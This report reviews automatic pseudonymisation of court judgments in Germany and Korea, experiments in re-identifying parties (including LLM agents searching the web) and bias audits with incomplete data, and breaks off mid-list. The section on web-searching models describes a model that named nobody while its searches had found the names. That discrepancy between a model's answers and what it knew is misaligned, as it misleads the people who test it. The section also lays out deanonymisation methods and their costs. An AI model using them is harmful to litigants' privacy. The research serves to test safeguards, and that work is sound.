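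Korean rules cover direct identifiers and "any other information identifying the persons involved". Hahm, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-DeID*, show how much identification depends on context. "Nari diner" becomes "A diner", because the word "diner" alone identifies nobody. Courts normally keep the names of public bodies, but one court hid a prison's name because the defendant and the victim were both officers there. Software that always treats a prison's name the same way will pseudonymise some judgments incorrectly.

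### Why the gold standard needs several annotators

To train and test the software, annotators first create a gold standard by marking the sensitive passages in a set of real judgments. Their mistakes limit what the test can measure. If the judgments contain 10,000 sensitive passages and the annotators mark only 9,700, software that finds exactly those 9,700 will score 100% recall, but its true recall is 97%. Evert says that gold standards in language technology are commonly about 97% correct, which is too low to test a claim of more than 99%.

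Her team calculated that five or six people need to work on each text. Annotators probably tend to overlook the same identifiers, such as a surname that is also an ordinary word, so each extra annotator helps less than if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two annotators who each missed 5% of identifiers would together miss only 0.25%, and a third would hardly be necessary. *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?* (Doan Dang and Werner, 2026) describes the latest version, in which at least five annotators marked each judgment and another person settled their disagreements.

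The team then replaced every marked passage with a realistic invented one so that it could use the texts on powerful computers outside the protected environment that held the originals.

### Training and scoring

The Erlangen researchers took GottBERT, a general German language model, and trained it further on half of the annotated judgments, with each word labelled as the beginning of an identifier, the continuation of one, or neither. They used a quarter of the judgments to adjust the settings and the last quarter to test the model.

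Specialised training greatly improved the detection of high-risk passages. In early tests on rent cases, a standard name-recognition tool found 39% of them. OpenRedact, an open-source tool adapted to this kind of work, found 87%, but about half of what it marked was wrong. A specially trained GottBERT model found 96%, and later versions reached about 99%.

Results also depend on what the tester counts. If a 1,000-word judgment contains 20 sensitive words, software that hides nothing still classifies 98% of the words correctly. Counting whole passages is better but can be too strict. If the software marks "Esser, Dieter" as two names instead of one, a strict test records a miss even though both names are hidden. The Erlangen team therefore wrote its own scoring program, which counts a passage as found if every sensitive word in it is hidden (Adrian and Heinrich 2026, *Unser Prototyp und das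 Projekt des Bayerischen Justizministeriums ALeKs*). Adrian and Heinrich also reject F1 for this task and give recall more weight than precision.

### Linking and replacing names

After finding the identifiers, the software has to work out which ones refer to the same person. In "Anna Keller lent Markus Keller €5,000. Keller never repaid her", the third "Keller" must be Markus, but software that only matches identical words can't identify him. Choi and colleagues give identical identifiers within a judgment the same symbol, which could treat "Markus Keller" and "Keller" as two people.

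The choice of replacement affects both privacy and later use:

| Replacement | Result | If the software misses a name | Use for later AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bars | ███ lent ███ €5,000. ███ never repaid her. | The real name stands out | The text no longer shows who did what |
| Letters | A lent B €5,000. B never repaid her. | The real name stands out | The text shows who did what, but contains no realistic names |
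| Invented names | Julia Brandt lent Stefan Brandt €5,000. Brandt never repaid her. | The real name looks like the invented ones | The text reads like an ordinary judgment, but the invented details may mislead |

Invented names offer some protection against the software's mistakes, since a reader can't easily tell which name is real. But an invented name may happen to belong to a real person, who then seems to have been in court. None of the three methods hides a job or a town unless the software also removes those details, and people may still be able to identify someone from what is left.

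Korean court staff replace the names of people, companies, institutions and even places with letters. According to Gene Lee, the head of the legal AI company LBox, the result is often so bare that nobody without prior knowledge of the case can understand it. He showed one such decision at a parliamentary conference in 2025 and said that excessive anonymisation reduces the value of court decisions as data for AI. LBox has a commercial interest in fuller text, but his complaint is plausible. A lawyer who uses a research tool to find a ruling about "company A" and "product B" can't tell which industry it concerns unless the court left that in the text.

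Software can take invented details from lists or have a language model write them. Lists work well for names and addresses but are hard to write for jobs or family relationships. Szawerna and Suchardt (2026), in *Fill-in-the-Blanks*, tested two small language models by removing the identifying details from English judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and from ten news articles in English and Swedish, then having the models fill the gaps.

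The researchers checked every replacement in the news articles by hand. About 30% of RoBERTa's replacements were acceptable, compared with 21% of Qwen's in English and 16% in Swedish. Random words of the right grammatical type were acceptable about 15% of the time.

The replacements also tended to be generic or stereotypical. In one Swedish text, RoBERTa changed the father from a part-time taxi driver to a doctor and the mother from a housewife to a nurse. It used the name "Trump" 30 times in 1,428 replacements. A study that used such texts to examine how courts treat men and women would partly measure the model's biases. In the court texts, between 1.1% and 1.6% of RoBERTa's replacements restored the exact detail that the researchers had removed.

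Szawerna and Suchardt chose models small enough to run on a local computer, and RoBERTa had to replace even long phrases with a single word. Larger models might do much better. The manual check covered only news articles, so the 30% may not apply to judgments.

### Results from Erlangen

The first Erlangen project, LeAK, began in 2020 with funding from the Bavarian justice ministry and covered district court judgments on rent and traffic. Its successor, AnGer, ran from 2023 to 2025 and extended the method to the higher regional courts, which mostly hear appeals. The results below come from AnGer's final report, FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis „Automatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen für E-Justice und Legal-Tech (AnGer)“*.

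| Judgments tested | Judgments used for training | Recall on high-risk passages |
|---|---|---|
| District courts, rent and traffic | The same kind | 99.34% |
| Higher regional courts, eleven areas of law | District courts only | 95.76% |
| Higher regional courts, ten of the eleven areas | District and higher regional courts | Over 99% |
| Regional courts, traffic accidents and construction | As above, plus a few from regional courts | Over 98.5% |

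The fall from 99.34% to 95.76% means that the software missed more than six times as many high-risk passages. The eleventh area, intellectual property, stayed difficult even after extra training, partly because the judgments contain many song titles and authors' names. Doan Dang and Werner report a recall of about 93% in this area.

An older FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg web page gives about 93% as the best recall for the higher regional courts as a whole. The team had less training data then, and the figure seems to cover all identifiers, including low-risk ones. The final model is no better by that measure. In general civil cases, it finds 93% of all identifiers, although it finds 99.7% of high-risk passages.

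The model is weakest on quasi-identifiers. In the higher regional courts, it found and correctly categorised only 53% of them, according to Doan Dang and Werner, though it may have hidden some of the rest under another label. The final report acknowledges that judgments from higher courts often need quasi-identifiers hidden as well, and says that the model does this, but a recall of 53% is weak support for the second claim.

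Some apparent errors are harmless. Doan Dang and Werner examined 117 judgments in which the software seemed to have missed exactly one high-risk passage. Only 19 were real misses. In 51, the software had mostly just divided the text differently from the annotators, and in 47, the annotators had overstated the risk or the passage was only a quasi-identifier. Such corrections probably explain why the final figures are higher than earlier ones. But they can only raise the score, because the researchers rechecked passages where the software and annotators disagreed, not names that both had overlooked. With five annotators, there should be few such names.

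The same team built and tested the software, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the original judgments. Because access was restricted, the team did not receive regional court judgments until July 2025, though it had planned to include them from the start. Commercial products are even harder to assess. The team had arranged to test one from Elephant Labs, but the company did not follow through.

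### Results from South Korea

Korean researchers can't get unaltered judgments, so Hahm and colleagues collected 4,500 published criminal judgments on violence, indecent assault and fraud. Wherever the court had replaced a detail with a letter, annotators recorded what kind of detail it was, using 595 labels such as "Korean name" or "internet café". The researchers then replaced the letters with details from lists, many of them based on government licensing databases, and trained models to find those details.

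The best Thunder-DeID model had an F1 of 0.991 for deciding whether a word needed hiding, and 0.897 when it also had to choose the right label. The Korean courts' automatic tool had an accuracy of 8% to 15% between 2019 and 2025, though this may not measure the same thing as the Thunder-DeID scores. Asia Business Daily reported in 2026 that AI now does this work in place of people, so the courts' figure may be out of date.

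K-LegalDeID, the dataset by Choi and colleagues, contains 2,000 judgments from 39 areas of law. Their model reached an F1 of 0.9923 on combined data in which about 83% of the sentences were online chat messages and only 13% came from these judgments. On the judgments alone, its F1 was 0.9438.

The score fell to 0.3658 when the researchers trained the model without any Thunder-DeID data and tested it on Thunder-DeID's judgments. Much of this drop probably comes from differences between the two teams' rules, for instance on where an address begins and ends. The model also labelled nearly every phone number as a security code, but this would still hide the numbers. Its word-by-word score was still 0.93. A court that buys such software also has its own rules, so it can't assume that the developer's score will hold for its judgments.

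The eight annotators of K-LegalDeID had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7352, a measure of agreement that works like Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators. This is low for a gold standard meant to support a score of 0.9923, though Choi and colleagues treat it as evidence of quality.

If two annotators each mark 5% of the words as sensitive, they would agree on 90.5% of all words by chance alone, because most words are obviously harmless. A kappa of 0.7352 then means that they agree on about 97.5% of words and disagree on about 2.5%. Half of those disagreements are words that only the first annotator marked, so about a quarter of that annotator's 5% is missing from the other's list. Scoring one annotator against the other would give an F1 of about 0.75.

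Software can score far above the level of agreement between annotators without being better than people, because it learns the conventions in the final labels, including arbitrary ones, and is tested against the same conventions. The test sentences were also easier than real ones, since their invented names and addresses came from the same generators as those in the training data. The published kappa doesn't show what the annotators disagreed about. The courts had already replaced names with letters in the texts they labelled, so they may have disagreed mostly about categories, such as whether "B" was a company or a place. If so, the software could be good at hiding identifying details even though the labels are uncertain.

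The gold standard can support the claim that the model reproduces K-LegalDeID's labels very well, but not the claim that it would hide 99% of identifiers in an unaltered Korean judgment. Only the courts can test the second claim, and their test should report recall separately, since both Korean teams' main results are F1 scores.

### How many judgments would leak a name

Software with high recall per mention can still leave identifiers in many judgments. Suppose it finds 99% of mentions and each judgment contains 40. If the errors were independent, the chance of finding all 40 would be 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about 33% of judgments would still contain at least one identifier.

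The errors are not independent, though. In the heise online interview *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert gives the example of a witness called Wiese. The software did not recognise her name because it is also the German word for "meadow", and it repeated the mistake throughout the judgment. Evert's 2024 slides, which spell the name "Weise", record seven misses in that judgment, a fifth of the 35 high-risk misses in the whole test.

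Because misses cluster, fewer judgments leak an identifier. In 100 judgments with 40 mentions each, a recall of 99% leaves 40 misses. These affect 40 judgments if each falls in a different one, but only one judgment if they are all mentions of the same witness, who then has no protection. A tester should therefore also report the share of judgments with at least one missed identifier and the share of people whose every mention the software hid.

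Clustered errors also affect some people more than others. Someone whose surname is an ordinary word could be exposed in every judgment that mentions her, and an average recall of 99% would not reveal this.

In Adrian and Heinrich's sample of 236 general civil judgments, the final AnGer model missed 17 of 5,544 high-risk passages, so at most 17 judgments (7%) would have contained a missed passage. That is much lower than 33%, but at 7%, more than 100,000 of 1.5 million judgments a year could still contain one.

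### Whether a person should check the result

According to Hessen's *Präsentation des Projektes JANO* (2026), courts in the German states of Hesse and Baden-Württemberg have used a pseudonymisation program called JANO for civil cases since December 2025. The idea came from the regional court in Hanau in 2023. JANO finds and marks identifiers, groups those that belong together, and suggests blacking them out or replacing them. The user makes the final decision and can replace all linked mentions at once. The presentation gives no recall or precision figures for JANO.

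Evert thinks it is a mistake to have people check the software's suggestions. She argues that people make more errors than good software, mostly by overlooking something in a long text. The better the suggestions are, the more users trust them and the less carefully they look for the remaining errors. Reading a text that is already 99% clean is also dull work. Evert would therefore use fully automatic software, but only for the courts, areas of law and types of text where tests have shown that it does better than people, and with monitoring for changes in how judges write.

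Some evidence supports her view. The Erlangen team used its models to check judgments that courts had already published, and concluded that the software does at least as well as current manual practice on the kinds of case it was trained for. However, the team compared software with people working by hand, while the courts propose to use both, and a reviewer who only adds redactions can't make the software's result worse. The team accepts in its final report that semi-automatic tools can speed up the work and sometimes improve it.

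Evert's stronger argument is that a human check may persuade a court to accept worse software. Bavaria is an example. In May 2026 it began a project to publish 50,000 decisions over the coming years using the tool ALeKS, with central offices at the higher regional courts checking the results, according to Bitkom (2026), a German industry association. Adrian and Heinrich say that ALeKS contains only the 2022 LeAK model, which was trained on rent and traffic cases from district courts, while the project also covers other courts and areas of law. The courts are relying on the reviewers to compensate for the model's narrow training.

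On the 236 civil judgments, the older LeAK model missed 239 high-risk passages, about one per judgment, while the newer model missed 17. Adrian and Heinrich project that over 50,000 decisions, the old model would miss about 50,600 passages and the new one about 3,600. Reviewers would have to catch 93% of the old model's misses just to match the new model working alone. The projection assumes that all the decisions resemble general civil cases from the Munich higher regional court, so the gap would be smaller if many of them are about rent or traffic. Adrian and Heinrich also belong to the team that built both models, so the comparison is not independent.

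The courts' main reason for a human check is responsibility. If nobody looked at the judgment, it is unclear whether the manufacturer, the ministry or the judge answers for a missed name. Evert understands this but does not consider it a technical argument. In 2024 she also described the human check as a way around the EU's AI Act, though Adrian and Heinrich point out that the Act does not treat software for anonymising judgments as high-risk.

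The technical arguments for a human check are better than the one about responsibility. Quasi-identifiers depend on context, and a clerk who knows the area may realise that the village has only one red house. The software's mistakes may also be easier to see than a tired person's. If the software has replaced every other witness's name with a letter, a Ms Wiese who appears seven times is easy to spot. This advantage disappears if the software uses invented names, because the reviewer would have to compare the text with the original to find a missed name.

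The main argument against manually checking every judgment is cost. At 15 minutes each, checking 1.5 million judgments a year would take 375,000 hours, or roughly 230 full-time staff. At an hour each, it would take more than 900 staff. A court could avoid much of this work by relying on the software alone for rent and traffic cases, where its recall on direct identifiers is about 99%, and assigning reviewers to cases where it does worse.

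A court could cheaply measure how much reviewers add. It could leave a known number of real names in 100 judgments that the software has processed and count how many its staff find under normal working conditions.

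## Experiments in identifying people in pseudonymised judgments

A judgment can identify someone even after software has removed every name. Suppose a court publishes a ruling about "A.", a swimming teacher in a town of 6,000 people who broke her hip at work on 12 March 2024. The town has only three swimming teachers, and the local newspaper named the one who went to hospital that day. Anyone who reads the judgment and finds the article can identify A. and learn whatever else the judgment says about her, such as her earlier treatment for alcohol dependence. Removing the town might not protect her, because a search for the job and the date could lead to the same article.

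The job, the town and the date are quasi-identifiers, and they put the person at risk of being identified here only because the article exists. The guidelines in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) therefore define quasi-identifiers by what an outsider might already know or be able to find. A date of birth usually qualifies, but the number of times someone went to the grocery store in a week does not.

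Researchers test pseudonymised judgments by asking people or software to identify the parties and counting the successes. With a statistical database, they could instead count how many people share each combination of details. Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, explains that this is impossible for a judgment, because the text can contain any kind of detail and nobody can list what an attacker already knows.

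### Attempts by people

In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) asked 54 law students to recover details that courts had hidden in 50 decisions, including the names of people, companies and towns. The students had internet access and up to 35 minutes per decision. They recovered 120 of the 484 hidden details (25%) with evidence that the researchers could confirm. People's names were harder to recover than other details, making up 37% of the hidden details that students faced but 24% of those they recovered. Shortened names and places, such as "J. D." for "John Doe", made up 23% of the hidden details but 45% of the recovered ones. The researchers chose the decisions to include many ways of hiding a detail, so the 25% is not an estimate for German decisions in general.

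Evert's team had six people attack ten district court judgments with many risky quasi-identifiers, under the same time limit. They identified an insurance company and a city but no natural person, and they made many wrong identifications. With only ten judgments, finding no natural person is still compatible with a true identification rate of up to about 26%. The team also tested 17 judgments from more prominent cases, in which annotators had replaced the identifying details with invented ones. A few attacks succeeded, mostly because the press had covered the case.

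A single outside source can greatly increase the risk of re-identification. EDV-Gerichtstag's *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* (2022) describes a 2019 study of Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases about medicine prices, in which Vokinger and Mühlematter re-identified the parties in 84% of cases by matching the rulings with official data. The parties were pharmaceutical companies, whose dealings with the state leave more public traces than a tenancy dispute does.

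### The Swiss study of language models

In *Anonymity at Risk*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) asked whether language models could identify people in pseudonymised judgments on a large scale. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court checked the models' guesses because only the court knew who the parties were. The models date from 2023 or earlier and could not search the web.

The first test used 7,673 rulings from 2019. Two small models trained on legal texts identified one person, and the other models identified nobody. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. It replied that the text did not contain the person, which the researchers thought might reflect OpenAI's privacy training.

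For the second test, the researchers identified the people in seven rulings by hand, using newspaper articles. None of the models from the first test could name any of them. The researchers then built a searchable collection of about 1,700 articles, including 1,000 unrelated ones, and gave the model each ruling along with the best-matching articles. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, though each gave a full name in only one case. The researchers had chosen rulings in which they knew the people could be identified, so these results are weak evidence of how often the method would work on an ordinary ruling.

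The third test used 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the person's name masked. Models saw the first 1,000 characters and made up to five guesses, and the best guess counted. The researchers devised four measures, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the right answer is Anna Keller:

- The partial name match accepts any correct part of the name, so "Anna Meier" counts.
- The last name match accepts "Anne Keller" but not "Anna Meier".
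- The weighted score is 0.35 times the partial match plus 0.65 times the last name match, which gives "Anna Meier" 0.35 and "Anne Keller" 1.
- The normalised Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to correct a guess, divided by the length of the true name. "Anne Keller" needs one change in 11 characters, or 0.09.

GPT-4 had a weighted score of 0.65, GPT-3.5 had 0.46, and no other model exceeded 0.31. These scores overstate how well the models identify people, because a common first name alone scores 0.35 and rarely identifies anyone. People with long Wikipedia biographies are also far better documented than most litigants.

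Larger models, longer input and training to follow instructions all raised the scores. On average, the gains from size levelled off at about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and most of the gains from length came within the first 2,000 characters. Paraphrasing the biographies lowered the scores only slightly, so the models were not simply recognising familiar sentences.

Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal for the time being in the vast majority of cases. They warned that it would grow as models gained search tools, and urged courts to repeat such tests regularly. The evidence for minimal risk was thin even then, because most of the models tested on the 7,673 rulings lacked the three factors that helped in the Wikipedia tests, and the strongest model was tested on only 50 rulings. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent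 Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) nevertheless reported the risk as low for well-anonymised Swiss cases.

### Models that search the web

Current models can search the web, compare the results and search again. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) and Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) tested such models on forum profiles and interviews. The real interviews come from a collection that the AI company Anthropic published after removing identifying details.

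| Study | Texts | Whose texts | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 profiles from the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed | People who had linked to their LinkedIn page | 67% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 real interviews | Scientists who discussed their past research | 27% |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | Scientists, creative workers and other professionals | 3.4% |
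| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews, based on real people's public information | People who had introduced themselves on Reddit | 47–48% (best five set-ups) |

The rates depend heavily on how much the people had put online. The 3.4% rate is probably the most relevant to ordinary people, though it counts only matches that the researchers could verify without a list of true names. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile. They note that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and that the main change is the lower cost.

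Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of Wen and Li's artificial interviews without searching, from what they had learned in training. A court can't prevent this by keeping its judgments out of search engines.

Wen and Li also found that a model's failure to name someone is weak evidence of safety. When they instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro not to identify anyone, it named nobody in 143 interviews, but its searches had found the person's name in 62% of the interviews. GPT-4's replies in the Swiss study may likewise understate its ability to identify people.

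Removing names gave limited protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names in those 143 interviews, in each of which at least one model had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still chose the right person. A court that replaces details with invented ones could face the same problem if enough true details remain.

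None of these 2026 experiments used judgments. The Swiss conclusion no longer describes what language models can do, but it may still be right about most cases. A search would find little about a routine rent dispute between two people who have never been in the news. The risk of identification has probably risen most for litigants whose cases reached the press and for professionals whose careers are described online.

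### Grading the risk in Korean divorce judgments

Divorce judgments contain many quasi-identifiers. Allard and colleagues describe an Ontario ruling that includes the dates of a couple's marriage and divorce, their daughter's date of birth, and the fact that they live near a Dr. James.

*C-QIRF* (2026) proposes a way to grade this remaining risk in Korean first-instance divorce judgments. The framework assumes that the court has already removed names, addresses and phone numbers. Reviewers then take each expression that might help identify someone, read it with the minimum necessary context, and grade it from 0 to 3 with help from a language model. The aim is to make reviews before release more consistent. The paper states that the grades are not estimates of the probability of re-identification, and it leaves validation to a later study.

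The grades are ordinal, so a 2 is riskier than a 1 but not necessarily twice as risky, and three expressions graded 1 don't add up to a 3. The probability of identifying someone also depends on things outside the text, such as whether a newspaper covered the divorce, who is looking and what tools they have. The phrase "a professional cellist" could get the same grade in two judgments, even if one cellist has a website with her wedding date and the other has no online presence.

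Courts could estimate the probability of identification at each grade by having attackers try to identify the people in a sample of judgments. Suppose the attackers tried 1,000 judgments at each grade and succeeded in 0, 2, 5 and 90 of them. The estimated probabilities would be 0%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 9%, for those attackers in that year. A court might then reasonably publish everything below grade 3. If the attackers instead succeeded in 0, 40, 60 and 90, the same policy would expose many more people. Even perfect agreement between reviewers on the grades would not show the court which of these results to expect.

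### Releasing more or releasing less

Courts can cite these studies to support either publishing or withholding judgments. Nyffenegger and colleagues hoped their results would persuade courts to publish more, and one identification in 7,673 rulings is a good argument for doing so. A court that prefers to withhold judgments can cite the five identifications out of seven, or the 85.3% from Wen and Li. If Germany published all of its roughly 1.5 million judgments a year, a rate of one in 7,673 would mean an identified person in about 200 of them, and a rate of 3.4% would mean one in about 51,000 of them. Neither rate comes from German judgments, so choosing between them is largely a guess.

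Most court judgments in Germany already go unpublished. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report for the country's freedom of information commissioners, covers regional, administrative and higher state courts in 2023 and 2024. The share of judgments published ranged from 1.5% in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6% in Bavaria. The higher administrative courts published 67.3%, so higher rates are possible.

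The German test is whether re-identification takes unreasonable effort, so the law does not require zero risk. Deuber and colleagues argue that their students' effort, on average 33 minutes and €7 per attack, was clearly reasonable, so the details the students recovered were not legally anonymous. Under Swiss law, it also matters what means the person holding the text has and whether they would bother to use them. Husi-Stämpfli and Gubser (2026), in *Zwischen Schutz und Scheinanonymität*, conclude that data holders must keep reassessing the risk as technology improves. They discuss companies that store data with a cloud provider, where the holder is known. But once a judgment is online, the holder could be anyone, and reassessing the risk later won't remove copies already made.

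A court could also rewrite the risky details. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 real interviews whose speakers a model had previously identified. Models identified 26 to 40 of the speakers after standard name removal, but only 0 to 7 after a language model had rewritten the revealing details. However, the rewritten texts kept only 72% to 76% of the information the researchers had set out to preserve. A loss that large could make a judgment useless as a precedent or a test case. In a medical negligence case, for example, the outcome may depend on the doctor's specialty, which can also help identify the people involved. Courts could instead publish the low-risk cases and keep the others for researchers with secure access.

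### What a court would have to measure

To choose a policy, a court needs to know in what share of its own judgments an attacker can still name a person after its usual pseudonymisation. It can draw a random sample of the judgments it plans to publish, have both human testers and current models try to identify the people and companies in them, and check the answers against the original files. Outsiders can't do this check reliably. The court should add extra cases that the press covered, and report results separately for each type of case and for people and companies.

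The sample has to be large. If attackers identify nobody in 3,000 randomly chosen judgments, the court can be 95% confident that the true identification rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, attacking 3,000 judgments with one model would cost $3,000 to $12,000. If Germany published all its judgments, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean that people could be identified in up to 1,500 judgments a year.

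The court should also count wrong identifications, since they can harm people unconnected to the case. On Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues' model made 226 correct identifications and 25 wrong ones. The court should also record the names a model finds in its searches, in case the model declines to give them in its answer.

The result also depends on which outside sources the attackers can use:

| Outside source | What it revealed |
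|---|---|
| News articles | Five of seven people in the Swiss rulings, and 23% of the sources German students reported using |
| Personal and company websites | 21% of the sources German students reported using |
| Official data on medicines | The companies in 84% of Swiss medicine-price cases |
| Public procurement database | Some of the companies in Swiss procurement cases |
| Published rent index | The city in a German rent case |
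| Other rulings in the same case | Details that one court had hidden and another had not |

A court should give its attackers access to at least these sources and paid registers. Deuber's students had no budget for paid sources, although German case law takes such sources into account in deciding whether the effort needed to identify someone is reasonable.

Personal knowledge is the hardest source of information to include in these experiments. Privacy researchers often use a "motivated intruder" test, in which a competent person with no prior knowledge of the case tries to identify the people in it from public sources. But in a divorce, the person most likely to recognise the couple is a neighbour, colleague or relative, who may need only the daughter's age and the month the husband moved out. A court could estimate this risk by giving some of the attackers in its experiment a list of possible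 names and a few facts about each couple that a neighbour would know.

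## Auditing for bias with incomplete data

Removing identifying details protects the people in a judgment, but it also removes information that a bias audit relies on. A bias audit compares how a system treats one group of people with how it treats another. Suppose a court uses software that flags defendants who seem likely to reoffend, and an auditor has these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
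| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffended and had been flagged | 280 (70%) | 260 (65%) |
| Did not reoffend | 600 | 600 |
| Did not reoffend but had been flagged | 180 (30%) | 90 (15%) |
| All flagged | 460 (46%) | 350 (35%) |

The software flagged 46% of Group A and 35% of Group B. This gap of 11 percentage points is the statistical parity difference, and calculating it takes only each person's group and the software's output. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders the software flagged, is 15 points higher for Group A. The average odds difference is 10 points, the mean of this gap and the 5-point gap in the share of reoffenders flagged. The last two measures also require knowing who reoffended.

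A gap between groups does not prove that the software is unfair, because the groups may differ in ways that justify it. But an auditor who can't calculate the gap has no reason to look further.

### What goes missing

Judgments rarely state a person's ethnicity, so an auditor might guess it from surnames. Suppose a tool's false positive rate is 30% for Group A and 15% for Group B, and 80% of the people she assigns to each group belong there. She would measure a rate of 27% for Group A (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15%) and 18% for Group B, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. If the court has replaced names with letters, she can't use this method.

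Missing cases can hide more of the bias. Suppose half of the 180 wrongly flagged people in Group A are absent from the records. Group A's measured false positive rate is then 90 out of 510, or about 18%, and the measured gap between the groups is less than 3 points. The auditor would see no sign of the problem in the remaining 1,910 records.

When court data omits judges' identities, an audit can miss biases that cancel out across judges. If one judge gives Group A sentences four months longer than comparable Group B sentences, and another gives them four months shorter, the average gap is zero. Software trained mainly on the first judge's rulings would still learn to treat Group A more harshly.

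### Simulated audits

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much poor data distorts an audit. They trained models on two public American datasets, then audited them for racial gaps using progressively worse data. One dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York state, and the model predicted who had public health insurance.

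The researchers randomly split each dataset 100 times, using 70% for training and 30% for the audit. The baseline was the gap in the full audit data, with its 95% confidence interval. Because the original models had fairly small gaps, the researchers also created versions with large ones by reassigning people between the groups.

They compared three kinds of access. In the first, the auditor receives only totals for each group, like those in the table above, with random noise added. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to tell from a total whether any particular person is in the data. Lowering a setting called epsilon adds more noise and gives more privacy. When epsilon is 0.5, each count is off by about 2 people on average, and when it is 0.05, by about 20. An error of 20 in the 90 wrongly flagged people in Group B would move their false positive rate by about 3 points,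 while an error of 2 would barely matter.

With the second kind of access, the auditor has individual records and either the model's predictions or the ability to run the model. With the third, she has the records but no access to the model, so she has to build a copy. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net worked in similar conditions when it tested a reconstruction of a fraud-detection model used by the family benefits agency.

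Zaccour and colleagues report how many of the estimates fell within the baseline interval. This does not measure how often an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion, since an estimate outside the interval can still be in the right direction. The ranges below cover both datasets and both small and large gaps. The rows on individual records apply only if the auditor has access to the model.

| What the auditor receives | Estimates within the baseline interval | Usual direction of error |
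|---|---|---|
| Noisy totals for all records, epsilon 0.5 | 100% | None |
| Noisy totals for all records, epsilon 0.05 | 63–99% | Either way |
| 30% of the records | 64–72% | Either way |
| All records, but 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% to 73% | Exaggerates small gaps, slightly understates large ones |
| All records, but without six of the model's predictors | Under 1% to 92% | Understates large gaps |
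| Synthetic records | Under 1% to 7% | Understates gaps |

Adding noise to group totals worked best because a total changes little when one person joins or leaves the group. The noisy totals became unreliable with very small epsilons or small samples. With 1,000 records, epsilon had to be about 0.5 or higher for them to be reliable.

Small samples of individual records could reverse the finding. In the parole data, the model flagged Black people more often, by about 7 points. In more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of the samples of 500, it appeared to flag white people more often. Reversals were very unlikely when the true gap was large.

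Missing predictors matter when the auditor runs the model herself, because without an important predictor the model makes different predictions, and a large gap between groups tends to shrink towards zero. If the organisation supplies the original predictions, removing predictors from the file doesn't change the gap. A court could therefore withhold sensitive details such as illnesses and still allow a sound check if it released the system's original outputs, each person's group and the actual outcome.

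Software generates synthetic records to resemble real ones. In data from one generator, PrivBayes, treatment looked equal no matter how large the true gap was. The other generators preserved some of the difference between small and large gaps but understated them. Zaccour and colleagues suggest that generators can remove unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities. They tested tables of data, not court texts, so the result may not apply exactly to synthetic judgments. The stereotyped replacements that Szawerna and Suchardt found suggest that synthetic texts would also distort an audit.

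*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, concludes that people should take a disparity seriously even if the auditor's data was imperfect, because incomplete data tends to understate disparities. This advice is reasonable when an auditor finds a large disparity in a large sample, but weaker for a small disparity in a few hundred records. It also fails if data is missing mostly for one group, as might happen if people without lawyers have thinner case files. This is because the simulations with missing values exaggerated disparities when the model was treating the groups about equally.

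The simulations also damaged the data in only one way at a time and compared only two groups, but published judgments can be few, selective and incomplete at once. Zaccour and colleagues say an auditor needs at least several hundred records per group even when the data is good, which are hard to obtain for combinations such as foreign women without lawyers.

Totals alone can be strong evidence of bias. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's software for detecting childcare benefit fraud, using only counts of the software's past decisions by gender. The analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. A court could publish similar counts for its own software without releasing a single judgment. Outsiders would have to trust the counts, though. An organisation can make its system look fair by choosing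 which records to share, a risk that Zaccour and colleagues also mention.

### Changing one detail in a case

An auditor who can run a system can test it for bias without knowing how it has treated real people. She can take one case, change the defendant from a man to a woman, and compare the two answers. Because the facts are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the change.

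*LLMs on Trial* does this on a large scale with Chinese criminal cases. It takes 1,100 judgments from an existing dataset that legal experts had annotated and varies 65 details that should not normally affect a sentence, with 161 possible values between them. Some details concern the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and household registration. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. Applying every value to every judgment gives 177,100 versions.

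Some details are legally relevant to certain crimes. A defendant's occupation, for example, matters in a bribery case because the law may punish an official differently. When the researchers tested a detail, they therefore left out the crimes to which it was legally relevant.

They asked 16 language models for sentences and measured three things:

- Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when the detail changes.
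- Bias is a change that tends to go in one direction, such as shorter sentences for women.
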